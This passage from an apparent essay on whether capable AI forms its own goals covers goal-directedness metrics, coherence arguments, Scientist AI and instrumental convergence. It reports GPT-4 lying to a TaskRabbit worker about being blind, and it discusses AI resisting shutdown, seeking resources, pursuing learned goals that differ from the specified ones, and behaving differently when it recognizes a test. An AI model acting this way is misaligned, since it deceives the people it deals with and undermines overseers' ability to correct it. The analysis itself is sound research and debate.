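- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that what it does affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
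- Consequentialism: it chooses between them by how good their outcomes would be.
- Scale: distant and long-term effects make a difference to its choices.
- Coherence: its parts work together on the plan it has chosen.
- Flexibility: it changes the plan when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of the properties on Ngo's list. A satnav that reroutes drivers around a traffic jam chooses by outcomes to a limited extent, but it doesn't account for the new jam that sending everyone down the same side street will cause. People also have these properties unevenly. Someone who sets an alarm for a morning run and then switches it off has shown planning without much coherence. Ngo's list lets us say in what respect one system is more goal-directed than another, rather than only whether each has goals.

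A high score on all six would not show whose goals the system was pursuing. An AI could plan decades ahead, foresee the consequences of its actions and adapt to setbacks with the aim of remaining under human control.

### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. Their score measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random. The system doesn't have to be good at reaching the goal. For each level of success it could achieve, they work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it, then use whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system does.

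In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right, with equal probability, and the mouse sees it and moves one way or the other. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting pattern is then a cheese-seeker that succeeds 80% of the time, which gives "towards" a probability of 0.8 and "away" a probability of 0.2. Random movement gives each 0.5. To score a prediction, one takes the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The result is 0 for an event that the prediction treated as certain and falls further below 0 the less likely the event seemed. On average, the scores are:

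- Assuming the mouse seeks cheese: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Assuming it moves at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that wandered at random would score 0. If there were eight corridors and only one led to cheese, a mouse that always took the right one would score ln 8, or about 2.08, because that would be much harder to do by luck.

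A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and fleeing the cheese every time is also unlikely to be one. They note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer thinks to measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness by the words it produces would be uninformative. The score may also be misleadingly low if the observer never thinks of the outcome the system is actually pursuing.

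The measure also doesn't always identify the goal the designer had in mind. In one simulation, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged a target area from one square to four and gave the agent the best possible strategy for reaching it. The agent's score for the official goal fell as that goal became easier. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, as though only those counted. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the same difficulty about the mouse, whose goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, since it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. They are right that the observer has to choose a description, but once the observer has chosen the goal and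 the options, the mouse's behaviour determines whether it scores 0.19 or 0.69.

To measure how goal-directed an instruction-following system is, an observer has to include the instructions in the calculation. An assistant that brings tea when someone asks for tea and coffee when someone asks for coffee isn't reliably directed towards either drink. Once the request is included, the assistant is strongly directed towards whatever drink the person wants. That counts as a goal by this measure, but hardly anyone would call wanting tea the assistant's own goal.

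### Five senses of "own"

Suppose a charity puts a general AI in charge of a small laboratory and tells it to cure whichever disease would let the charity's money save the most years of life. The AI chooses an inherited kidney disease that kills children. After ten months, it asks to keep the laboratory for another year.

The most ordinary explanation is that a cure depends on the shape of a certain protein, and finding that shape will take another year. Nobody at the charity has heard of the protein. Finding its shape is the assistant's own goal in the sense that the assistant set it for itself as a subgoal, which the AI researcher Pei Wang would call a derived goal. Ngo told Filan that even an obedient AI has to plan and achieve subgoals to do what a person has asked.

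*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts a case from safety tests of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The plan to deceive the worker emerged while the model was carrying out a task that people had given it. A subgoal like this, even an unwelcome one, normally lasts only as long as it is useful. If another laboratory published the shape of the protein, for example, the research assistant would have no reason to keep looking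 for it.

Curing the kidney disease is the assistant's own goal in a slightly richer sense, because it chose this task from thousands. The charity supplied only the criterion, years of life saved. If better figures showed that the money would save more years in malaria research, the assistant ought to switch, and it might no longer need this laboratory. The cure is strictly speaking a large subgoal, a means of saving years of life, but choosing a whole project takes more discretion than choosing the next experiment. If the charity had named the kidney disease itself, the assistant would still have set itself the same protein problem, but it would not have chosen the task.

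Suppose instead that the assistant's training rewarded experiments with clear results, because these usually meant progress, and that it now pursues clear results. It seeks another year because the laboratory is producing them, though most are useless to the children. The specified goal, which is the one designers or users meant the system to have, was a cure. The learned goal, which is the one the trained system pursues, is clear results. This goal is the assistant's own in the sense that nobody else asked for it, but the assistant didn't choose it either and may never have compared it with any other. Arghal and colleagues found weak evidence of something similar when their language model, told only to reach the goal square, picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. They suspect that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

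The assistant could also have changed its mind. Perhaps it started with the cure as a final goal, read thousands of accounts by patients and their parents, and concluded that relieving pain mattered more than prolonging life. It now wants the laboratory for work on painkillers. A final goal that a system has examined and revised seems more its own than an unnoticed product of training. But if the assistant's final goal was always to give the charity what the charity would want on reflection, that goal hasn't changed, and the assistant has only corrected its reading of the instructions. Even a real revision would have relied on some standard for judging goals, which the assistant presumably got from its training or from the patients' accounts.

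The children need the cure, and their lives will go worse without it. The cure may not matter to the assistant in that way. In this sense, a goal is a system's own if it is grounded in the system's needs or interests, so that the system itself gains or loses by the result. The assistant could work devotedly on the disease for thirty years and be no better off for curing it. Staying in operation would be a more plausible candidate for such a goal, if closing the laboratory meant shutting the assistant down. But an assistant with no interests might resist a shutdown only because it can't cure anyone once it is off. Protecting itself would then be a subgoal of curing the disease, as finding the shape of the protein is.

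The charity receives the same request in every version of the story, and the assistant's other behaviour may reveal little more about its goal. A result by MacDermott and colleagues implies that if everything the assistant does for the patients has its effect through the laboratory, its behaviour will look at least as strongly directed towards what happens in the laboratory as towards the patients' health. Their measure of goal-directedness therefore can't distinguish the means from the end. Asking the assistant for its reasons would not settle the matter either, since self-reports are weak evidence about what goes on inside a model, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

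The charity would learn more by changing the circumstances. It could give the assistant the protein's shape and see whether the request went away. It could offer a way to find a cure faster but with messy data, or guarantee that the assistant would keep running elsewhere. None of these tests is conclusive, because an assistant that recognized them as tests might behave as the charity hoped. But they would separate explanations that ten months of ordinary work had not.

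These differences matter to the argument that a competent AI will form its own goals, because competence makes an AI much more likely to have its own goals in some of these senses than in others. A system that can handle unforeseen situations will surely set itself subgoals, and people will often let it choose its tasks. But people who worry about AI having its own goals usually mean goals that nobody specified, or a system that has rejected the goals it was given, and the assistant's interest in a protein is not evidence of either.

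### Where human goals come from

The assistant's goals could be its own even though people built it, trained it and told it what to do, since human goals also come from elsewhere. Nobody chooses to enjoy sugar or to fear falling. OpenEvo's *Goals, Behaviors, and Outcomes*, a teaching resource from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, describes a "genetic starter kit" that prepares people to learn from their culture how to think about goals. Rajcic and Søgaard note that people keep updating their goals as their environment, economy and society change.

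A woman might spend her career looking for a cure for the kidney disease that killed her brother. Her capacity to love him came from evolution, her idea that a clever girl might become a scientist came from her parents and the era she grew up in, and her research methods came from her teachers. It would still be odd to tell her that the goal wasn't hers. She can also have goals of her own in each of the five senses. She sets herself subgoals, chooses projects by her funder's criteria, has probably acquired a taste for prestige that nobody meant her to have, could decide that pain relief matters more, and has something to lose if she fails. Evans, Robbins and Bryson may be right that people choose a machine's ends, but that alone doesn't show that the ends can't also be the machine's.

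Unlike genes, an AI company has purposes, and a goal that somebody installed for their own benefit may seem less one's own than a goal that evolved. But parents also shape their children deliberately, sometimes for their own benefit. A man whose parents made him practise the violin from the age of three may love it at forty, and it is presumably his own goal because he could have examined it and given it up. Developers still have more control than parents do. His parents couldn't adjust his desires directly or restore the old ones when they changed, but a developer that dislikes an AI's revised goal can try to train it away or go back to an earlier version of the model.

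People may not know their own goals through introspection as well as they suppose, either. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests that even the beliefs and desires people experience result from some parts of the mind taking the intentional stance towards other parts, or towards the whole. If so, a woman who reports that she wants to cure the disease is partly observing herself, and AI should not have to meet a standard of self-knowledge that she fails.

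Of the five senses, only the one based on needs comes close to requiring a particular origin. Some people would say that nothing can have interests unless it is alive or descends from things that had to survive. Teleosemantic theories of representation, which Goldstein and Levinstein include in their survey, have a similar requirement. On these theories, what an internal state represents depends on its function, which many of them trace to a history of selection. Humans have such a history. An AI might have one too, if training counts as selection because it strengthens what works and weakens what doesn't. If only the evolution of living things counts, then today's AI systems lack the origin they would require to have needs of their own.

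## Must a generally capable system have goals at all?

All five senses of "own" apply only to a system that has goals. Some AI safety researchers have argued that a sufficiently competent system must have goals, or at least behave as though it did, because inconsistent choices lead to needless losses. This is called the coherence argument. In the simplest case, a system pays to make a series of trades that leave it with what it had at the start.

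### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose the AI that runs the umbrella shop needs a warehouse. It has found three, called Ash, Birch and Cedar, and has ranked them by rent, distance and size:

| Warehouse | Rent | Distance | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Birch | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Cedar | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Given any two options, the AI prefers the one that ranks higher on at least two of rent, size and distance. This sensible-sounding rule makes its preferences circular. It prefers Ash to Birch (on rent and distance), Birch to Cedar (on rent and size), and Cedar to Ash (on distance and size).

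Now suppose that the AI has the lease on Cedar and $100 in cash, and will pay $1 to swap a warehouse for one it prefers. A landlord who has worked this out offers it three swaps:

- Cedar for Birch, which leaves it with $99
- Birch for Ash, which leaves it with $98
- Ash for Cedar, which leaves it with $97

The AI has the same warehouse as before and $3 less. After 33 rounds it would have $1 left. No utility function fits these preferences, because Ash would need a higher number than Birch, Birch a higher number than Cedar, and Cedar a higher number than Ash. An AI that assigned them 3, 2 and 1 would make the first two swaps and refuse the third.

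Philosophers call this a money pump. In the cases Johan Gustafsson examines in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers were coming.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, treats the money pump as one of many mistakes in which some other available strategy does strictly better. One of his examples is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people, while a liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one. An administrator who pays for the transplant but turns down ten such machines could have saved thirty people with the same money. To avoid mistakes like this, the administrator has to spend as if each life had a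 consistent price, even if they never think about pricing a life.

Most real choices involve uncertainty, and for these the argument uses expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. On the cold-house owner's scale, which ran from 10 (warm and cheap) down to 0 (cold), a cheap repair with a 70% chance of working has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. That beats an expensive plumber who is certain to succeed, at 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

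- Completeness: given any two options, it either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

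According to the coherence argument, an agent that breaks any of these conditions is open to sure losses, and a very capable AI won't accept sure losses, so it will appear to maximise expected utility. People often add that it will therefore have goals, and will seek resources and resist shutdown to reach them. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But a machine much cleverer than people might still look coherent to them, because they couldn't spot its remaining mistakes.

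The hospital example contains a goal from the start. Paying for the transplant is a mistake only because the administrator wants to save lives, and losing $3 to the landlord is a mistake only if the AI or its owner has a use for the money. Yudkowsky says that coherence doesn't determine what to value, and it is harder still to see how coherence could show that a system values anything.

### A utility function for anything

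The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah takes this point further, in an objection that Grace (2021) sets out and replies to in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. He argues that any behaviour fits some utility function. For example, a creature that just twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch the creature in fact makes after each possible history of the world, and 0 to anything else. It does this without any regard for what happens next.

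The same trick applies to the AI with the warehouses. Perhaps it wanted to hold the three leases in turn and thought $3 a fair price. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home hasn't been cheated by the airline either. Letting utilities depend only on the state of the world at a single moment could prevent this reading, but it would also rule out ordinary goals, such as keeping a promise for a year. If every possible behaviour fits some utility function, we can't predict anything about what an AI will do from the fact that its behaviour fits one. Richard Ngo, whose list of abilities makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, agrees with Shah.

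Grace replies first that coherence can matter without making any behaviour impossible, since it could still make some behaviour much more likely. Second, finding a utility function that fits an AI's behaviour doesn't show that the AI is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences it really has. Grace imagines an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. A utility function that favours this exact sequence of deals would fit the assistant's behaviour, but if the assistant is actually driven by a preference for better memberships and for saving money, it has a reason to change.

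The pressure to change could come from the assistant itself, from the people or selection processes that produce it, or from competition with more coherent systems. Grace expects the result to be a more coherent version of the original that still cares about gyms and money, rather than an AI that values odd sequences of transactions. Because it would waste less effort working against itself, it would also be more goal-directed in the everyday sense.

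Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace points out that people have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, and cites the Allais paradox. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so Independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

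Grace's reply works well for an AI that already has preferences, because coherence could make them more consistent and more forceful. It doesn't explain how an AI without preferences would acquire them, and Grace accepts that the argument may not apply to a system that has only a tendency to behave in certain ways.

### Choosing without a complete ranking

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no one has proved what the coherence argument needs, even for an AI that has preferences. According to Thornley, the theorems people cite either don't involve sure losses or assume part of the conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, connects four conditions with expected utility, but it doesn't show that violating them leads to any loss. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that, but they need assumptions of their own.

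Thornley concentrates on Completeness. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it might still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent one, because it would have to assign the two options equal numbers, and improving either option would then make the agent prefer it. Having to choose doesn't remove the gap, because the agent could choose arbitrarily. Decision theorists have doubted Completeness since the modern field began. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann, two of the field's leading figures, were among those who rejected it as a requirement of rationality.

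Thornley's solution to the exploitation of agents with preferential gaps is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Without the policy, an agent that has the egg may swap it for the album, since it has no preference between them. It may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, again having no preference, and so lose a dollar for nothing. With the policy, an agent that has given up the egg refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the policy never makes it act against a preference and protects it from every money pump of this kind. The agent must remember what it has turned down, however, or it could still lose the dollar.

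Gustafsson defends all four conditions as requirements of rationality, but his money pumps for the other three assume Completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences. A better reply is that giving up Completeness creates problems elsewhere. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if an agent has gaps over a rich enough range of options, Independence conflicts with another plausible principle. The principle is that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This conflict is a problem for a theory of rational choice, but it is much less clear that it would hinder a machine at work, since an agent can break a plausible principle without losing money.

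Engineers might break one of the conditions on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a robot that ranks options first by how well they follow its user's instruction about whether to shut down, and considers its task only to break ties. The robot breaks Continuity because no chance of finishing the task, however high, could make up for the smallest risk of disobeying.

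This robot still has goals, and so does the agent with the egg. Thornley's objection counts against the claim that a capable AI must rank everything on a single scale, but not against the claim that it must want something. The objection does weaken the argument from competence to goals in one respect, because a decision in an unforeseen situation needn't reveal even a ranking. The AI in the cold house may call the plumber without having ranked dry ceilings above a low bill, just as a person may choose between two jobs by tossing a coin.

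### Do present models choose consistently?

Language models offer some evidence on whether more capable systems make more coherent choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a utility function fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the preferences they checked were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for choices between investment portfolios, with transitivity scores from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. But the models broke another standard condition, that adding a third option shouldn't change the preference between the first two.

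A utility function may also fit one list of choices but fail to predict new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested models on series of graded statements, each of which should have won more comparisons than the one before it. The models were less coherent than the earlier work suggested, and letting a model reason before answering seemed to affect coherence more than its size did.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) come closest to testing whether such preferences are goals. They fitted a utility ranking to the choices of seven models, and it correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks presented as competitions, in which a sponsor would reward a winning entry by funding something the model had ranked either high or low. Language-model judges, who weren't told which entry was which, preferred the work done for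 the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, their work won 76.8% of comparisons, so they were capable of better work.

The models did respond to some consequences, though. When winning would fund something generally harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research in which models' preferences did influence their donation advice. But Zhou and Ackerman's main result shows that a model can have a highly consistent ranking of outcomes without working harder for the ones it ranks first. We would expect a person's goal to make at least some difference to their effort.

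### Services instead of agents

If coherence doesn't require a capable system to have goals, it should be possible to design one without goals of its own. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes such a design, called comprehensive AI services. It would consist of many systems that each perform a task, such as translating a text or designing a part, rather than one artificial mind that can do everything. Some of these services would develop new services. The collection would be general because it could produce whatever ability people asked for next, and agents would be one kind of product among others.

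The charity looking for a cure could use services like these in place of its research assistant. One would search the literature for possible causes of the kidney disease, another would predict the shape of the protein, and a third would propose experiments and list their costs, benefits and risks. The charity's staff would choose which experiments to run. If they needed a kind of microscope analysis that no service offered, they would ask a development service to build one that did. Each service would finish its job and stop, and none would have curing the disease as its goal.

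Advice can steer people. A service that scored well whenever its client got good results might learn to oversell the plan it rates highest. Drexler suggests instead scoring each plan by how well it would turn out if the client adopted it, which gives the service no reason to influence the decision.

Drexler also argues that a system made of rational agents needn't behave like a single rational agent. For example, a service that ranked the three warehouses only by rent would be consistent, as would one that ranked them only by distance or only by size. But a majority of the three services would prefer Ash to Birch, Birch to Cedar and Cedar to Ash.

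By Bryson's definition, each service is intelligent if it responds well to the situations it deals with. It is less obvious that the collection as a whole would do the right thing at the right time. In the cold house, a frost service could drain the pipes promptly if someone had ordered one. If nobody had thought of frost, something would have to notice the problem, choose a service to handle it and authorise that service to act while the owner was on a plane. A person with enough time could do this. A program that did it for every kind of emergency would be using much of the discretion that Drexler wanted to keep out of any one system, although it could still be carrying out the owner's standing instructions. Drexler accepts that people might use the services to build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

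### An AI that only answers questions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, go further and propose Scientist AI, a system that doesn't act at all. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system never has to settle on a single theory. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to the theory that the pipes in the cold house have no insulation, and 0.3 to the theory that they are insulated. If the chance of the pipes freezing tonight is 0.9 without insulation and 0.1 with it, the system's overall probability that they will freeze is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

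A forecaster could still acquire a goal by accident, since one way to make accurate forecasts is to make them come true. A widely believed election forecast might change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues propose fixing the training objective so that it doesn't depend on the system's effects on the world. They would also choose an objective with only one best solution, the correct probabilities. More computing power should then bring the system closer to that solution and leave less room for a hidden agenda. Users could also ask what would happen in an imagined world where the system didn't exist or had no influence, so it would gain nothing from the effects of its answers.

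Scientist AI's designers foresee it helping human scientists, helping to develop more advanced AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for AI agents. In that last role, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set. The designers haven't yet shown that such a system would match the abilities of agents. But the design is a reply to the claim that understanding requires goals, because Scientist AI is meant to predict even deceptive agents without sharing their aims.

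Whether Scientist AI is intelligent by Bryson's standard depends on what counts as acting. If giving a correct answer is doing the right thing, Scientist AI is intelligent whenever someone asks it a question. But Bryson requires a system to respond to its situation, and Scientist AI responds only to questions. It could know everything needed to save the pipes and still fail to prevent them from bursting at three in the morning, when nobody is likely to ask about them. To save them in time, it would need to be connected to something that monitors the house and can turn a valve.

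### Why people build agents anyway

A short program can make that connection. It could ask a good predictor how likely each of three plans for the umbrella shop is to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. If the answers are 4%, 7% and 2%, the program carries out the first step of the second plan, reports what happened and asks again. The predictor still only answers questions, but the combined system plans, compares outcomes and adapts to setbacks. It has a goal, which came from whoever wrote the program.

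Language models have followed a similar path. Developers first trained them to predict text, then used further training and added tools to make them act. By early 2025, Bengio and colleagues were describing the leading companies as focused mainly on agents that could pursue goals across almost all human tasks. As of December 2026, AI agents are ordinary commercial products. They work alone or in large teams and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

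Bryson's phrase "at the right time" helps to explain the demand for agents. Advice is less useful when the person who has to act on it is asleep, busy or too slow to act in time. Customers can also save money by letting the system carry out its own recommendations, particularly if they would have approved nearly all of them without much thought. Drexler's claim that a single general agent would offer no compelling value looks much weaker now than it did in 2019, since many people pay for agents that can do many kinds of task. His wider picture of AI as services has held up better, because an agent that fixes a fault in a program, reports back and stops is quite like one of those services, even if the same model could have booked a flight instead.

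A capable system doesn't have to be an agent, but people have strong reasons to build agents, and they are doing so. This doesn't show that intelligence requires goals, because people give these systems their goals. But because people want agents, a safe design isn't enough. Scientist AI's safeguards are meant to stop it from becoming an agent by accident, and they wouldn't stop a customer from writing a short program that turns it into one. A developer could refuse to allow this, but would then have to compete with companies that sell a predictor and such a program together.

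## Do the subgoals a system sets itself become goals of its own?

People who build an agent can give it a goal, but they can't list every step towards it, because the steps depend on what happens along the way. Suppose the AI that runs the umbrella shop learns in August that its only supplier has gone bankrupt. It still has to reach $1,000,000 by the end of January, though nobody has told it anything about suppliers. It can work backwards from the target:

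1. To reach $1,000,000, the shop has to sell another 40,000 umbrellas.
2. To sell that many, it has to have them in the warehouse by October, when the rain starts.
3. To have them by October, it has to order from a new factory by 25 August.
4. To avoid ordering a bad batch, it has to test samples from several factories first.
5. To get samples in time, it has to write to the factories today.

Each line adds a subgoal that depends on a belief, such as that shipping takes five weeks. The AI can carry out only the last subgoal straight away.

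Pei Wang explains in *A General Theory of Intelligence* why a capable system can't avoid this. Unless a goal is very simple, achieving it takes a sequence of steps. Evolution fixed the steps an animal follows by instinct, and a programmer fixes those of a conventional computer program. A system that has to reach its goal in circumstances that have never arisen before must produce the steps itself.

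A system can have a subgoal without representing it. It might choose actions by predicting the long-run result of each one and taking the best, so that it never needs to represent a target such as "samples by Friday". But if it emails the factories, then phones them, then pays for a courier, and stops only when the samples arrive, its behaviour is organised to bring about their arrival, which is enough for having a goal in the sense used here.

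So generality supports part of the argument from competence to goals. A system that handles long tasks in unforeseen situations will set itself goals that nobody listed, but it won't necessarily pursue any of them for their own sake. These goals normally last only as long as they are useful, like the research assistant's interest in the protein. They can still be unwelcome while they last, as when GPT-4 deceived the TaskRabbit worker.

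### Subgoals that suit almost any goal

Some subgoals are useful for so many purposes that one might predict them without knowing a system's final goal. In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a similar idea, the instrumental convergence thesis. It states that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals because these would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These subgoals include staying in operation, gaining resources, and improving one's own intelligence and technology.

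Staying in operation is on the list because an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it is still running. The research assistant, for example, can't cure anyone once it is off. Resources are on the list because, Bostrom argues, an agent with good enough technology could use matter and energy for almost any goal, and could use any surplus for faster computers, backups and defences.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent may struggle to resist. Most people file a tax return, which averts trouble that would get in the way of many other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI might likewise keep itself running without any fear of being switched off.

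The argument doesn't work for every final goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gathering resources or inventing technology would only delay the milk. An AI whose sole goal was to shut itself down would have no reason to protect itself either. Bostrom himself limits the reason for survival to agents whose goals extend some way into the future, and the reason for gaining resources to cases where they are worth what it takes to get them. An agent may find no resources worth pursuing if its rivals have already taken everything within reach.

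A small goal does not necessarily escape the argument. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had miscounted, and then gather more resources for further checks. Suppose the agent scores 1 for success and is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. A recount that made it 99.99% sure would add 0.0009 to its expected score. If recounting carries no penalty and the agent has nothing better to do, it will recount. If its designers subtracted 0.001 from its score for each recount, it would stop. A small goal can therefore escape the argument through a penalty or a stopping rule, and designers can supply either. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it is to promote a goal. For example, it is unclear whether a recount promotes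 the making of 32 paperclips when there are already 32.

### What if nobody knows the AI's goals?

Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would be valuable to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue, which people often confuse. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Predicting what an AI will do requires the second claim.

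To test it, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about its desires. A utility function, D, gives a number D(W) to each possible world W, meaning each way that things might turn out. Gallow treats Sia's desires as a random draw from all the possible functions. We expect the same number for every world, think it equally likely to be too high or too low by any given amount, and learn nothing about one world's number from another's. If P_A(W) is the probability that act A will lead to W, the expected utility of A is Σ P_A(W) × D(W), and Sia prefers A to B when

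Σ [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] × D(W) > 0

The terms in square brackets add up to zero, so the average value of D cancels out. This leaves a sum of deviations from that average, each as likely to be positive as negative. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, whatever A and B are. If its only options are to allow a shutdown or prevent one, it has a 50% chance of preferring each.

With three or more options, some become more likely than others. One bias favours acts that leave less to chance. If the values of D follow a bell curve, the spread of our estimates of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of Σ P_A(W)². This is 1 for an act certain to lead to one world, and √(4 × 1/16) = 0.5 for an act equally likely to lead to any of four. Sia might love or hate the certain outcome, whereas good and bad outcomes partly cancel out in the gamble. The certain act is therefore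 more likely to be either the best or the worst on the list. The effect can be modest. For example, three acts in Gallow's illustration have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow sees no reason to think this bias favours gaining resources or technology. A cleverer Sia might be less predictable to itself.

Another bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others over the next four days. It will take today's only if it likes that prize best of the five, so the probability that it waits is 4 in 5. This bias isn't a desire for power or even for survival, as another of Gallow's examples shows. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and face the same choice again if it survives. If Sia picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, random desires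 make it much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, but does find a bias in many decisions towards keeping one's present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires keeping them. Gallow also warns that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

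These results depend heavily on drawing Sia's desires at random. Under Gallow's assumptions, knowing that Sia likes a world with a thousand umbrellas doesn't help us predict whether it likes a world with a thousand and one. The goals people give agents are much more regular. A customer usually wants more of something over weeks or years, and Bostrom's reasoning holds up well for such goals, because an agent that is running and has money can sell more umbrellas than one that is switched off and has no money. Gallow acknowledges that training for a task may make a desire to perform it more likely than other desires, but sets this aside to see what rationality alone implies. It seems that the pressure towards survival and resources comes mainly from the content of an agent's goals, and that intelligence adds the skill to act on it.

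Researchers dispute how dangerous that pressure is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss Gallow's result and say the exact strength of convergence arguments is still under investigation. They also point out that a country can seek power without destroying every rival, so an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to wipe out humanity. Either way, an AI that resisted shutdown to sell umbrellas would still be pursuing the target its examiner set.

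### When a subgoal outlives its purpose

A subgoal could become a goal of its own if the system kept pursuing it after the reason for it had gone. Wang built this possibility into NARS, a reasoning system designed to work with too little knowledge, time and memory. People give NARS its original goals, and it derives further goals from these and its beliefs. If it has A as a goal and a belief that achieving B will help to bring about A, it can derive B as a goal.

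NARS doesn't pursue B at once, because B might conflict with something more important. It first uses the new goal to adjust B's desire-value, which measures how well the evidence supports the statement "B is desired". Several goals can raise or lower the same desire-value. NARS actively pursues B only if the desire-value gets high enough, and B then competes with all the system's other goals for processing time.

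From then on, NARS treats B independently of A. In an ordinary program, a subroutine ends when the routine that called it ends, but a derived goal in NARS can outlast its parent. Wang gives two reasons. Remembering where every goal came from, and checking each time, would take more resources than the system has. A derived goal may also remain useful after its parent is gone, because other goals depend on it or it will be needed again, and the system can't reliably predict whether it will.

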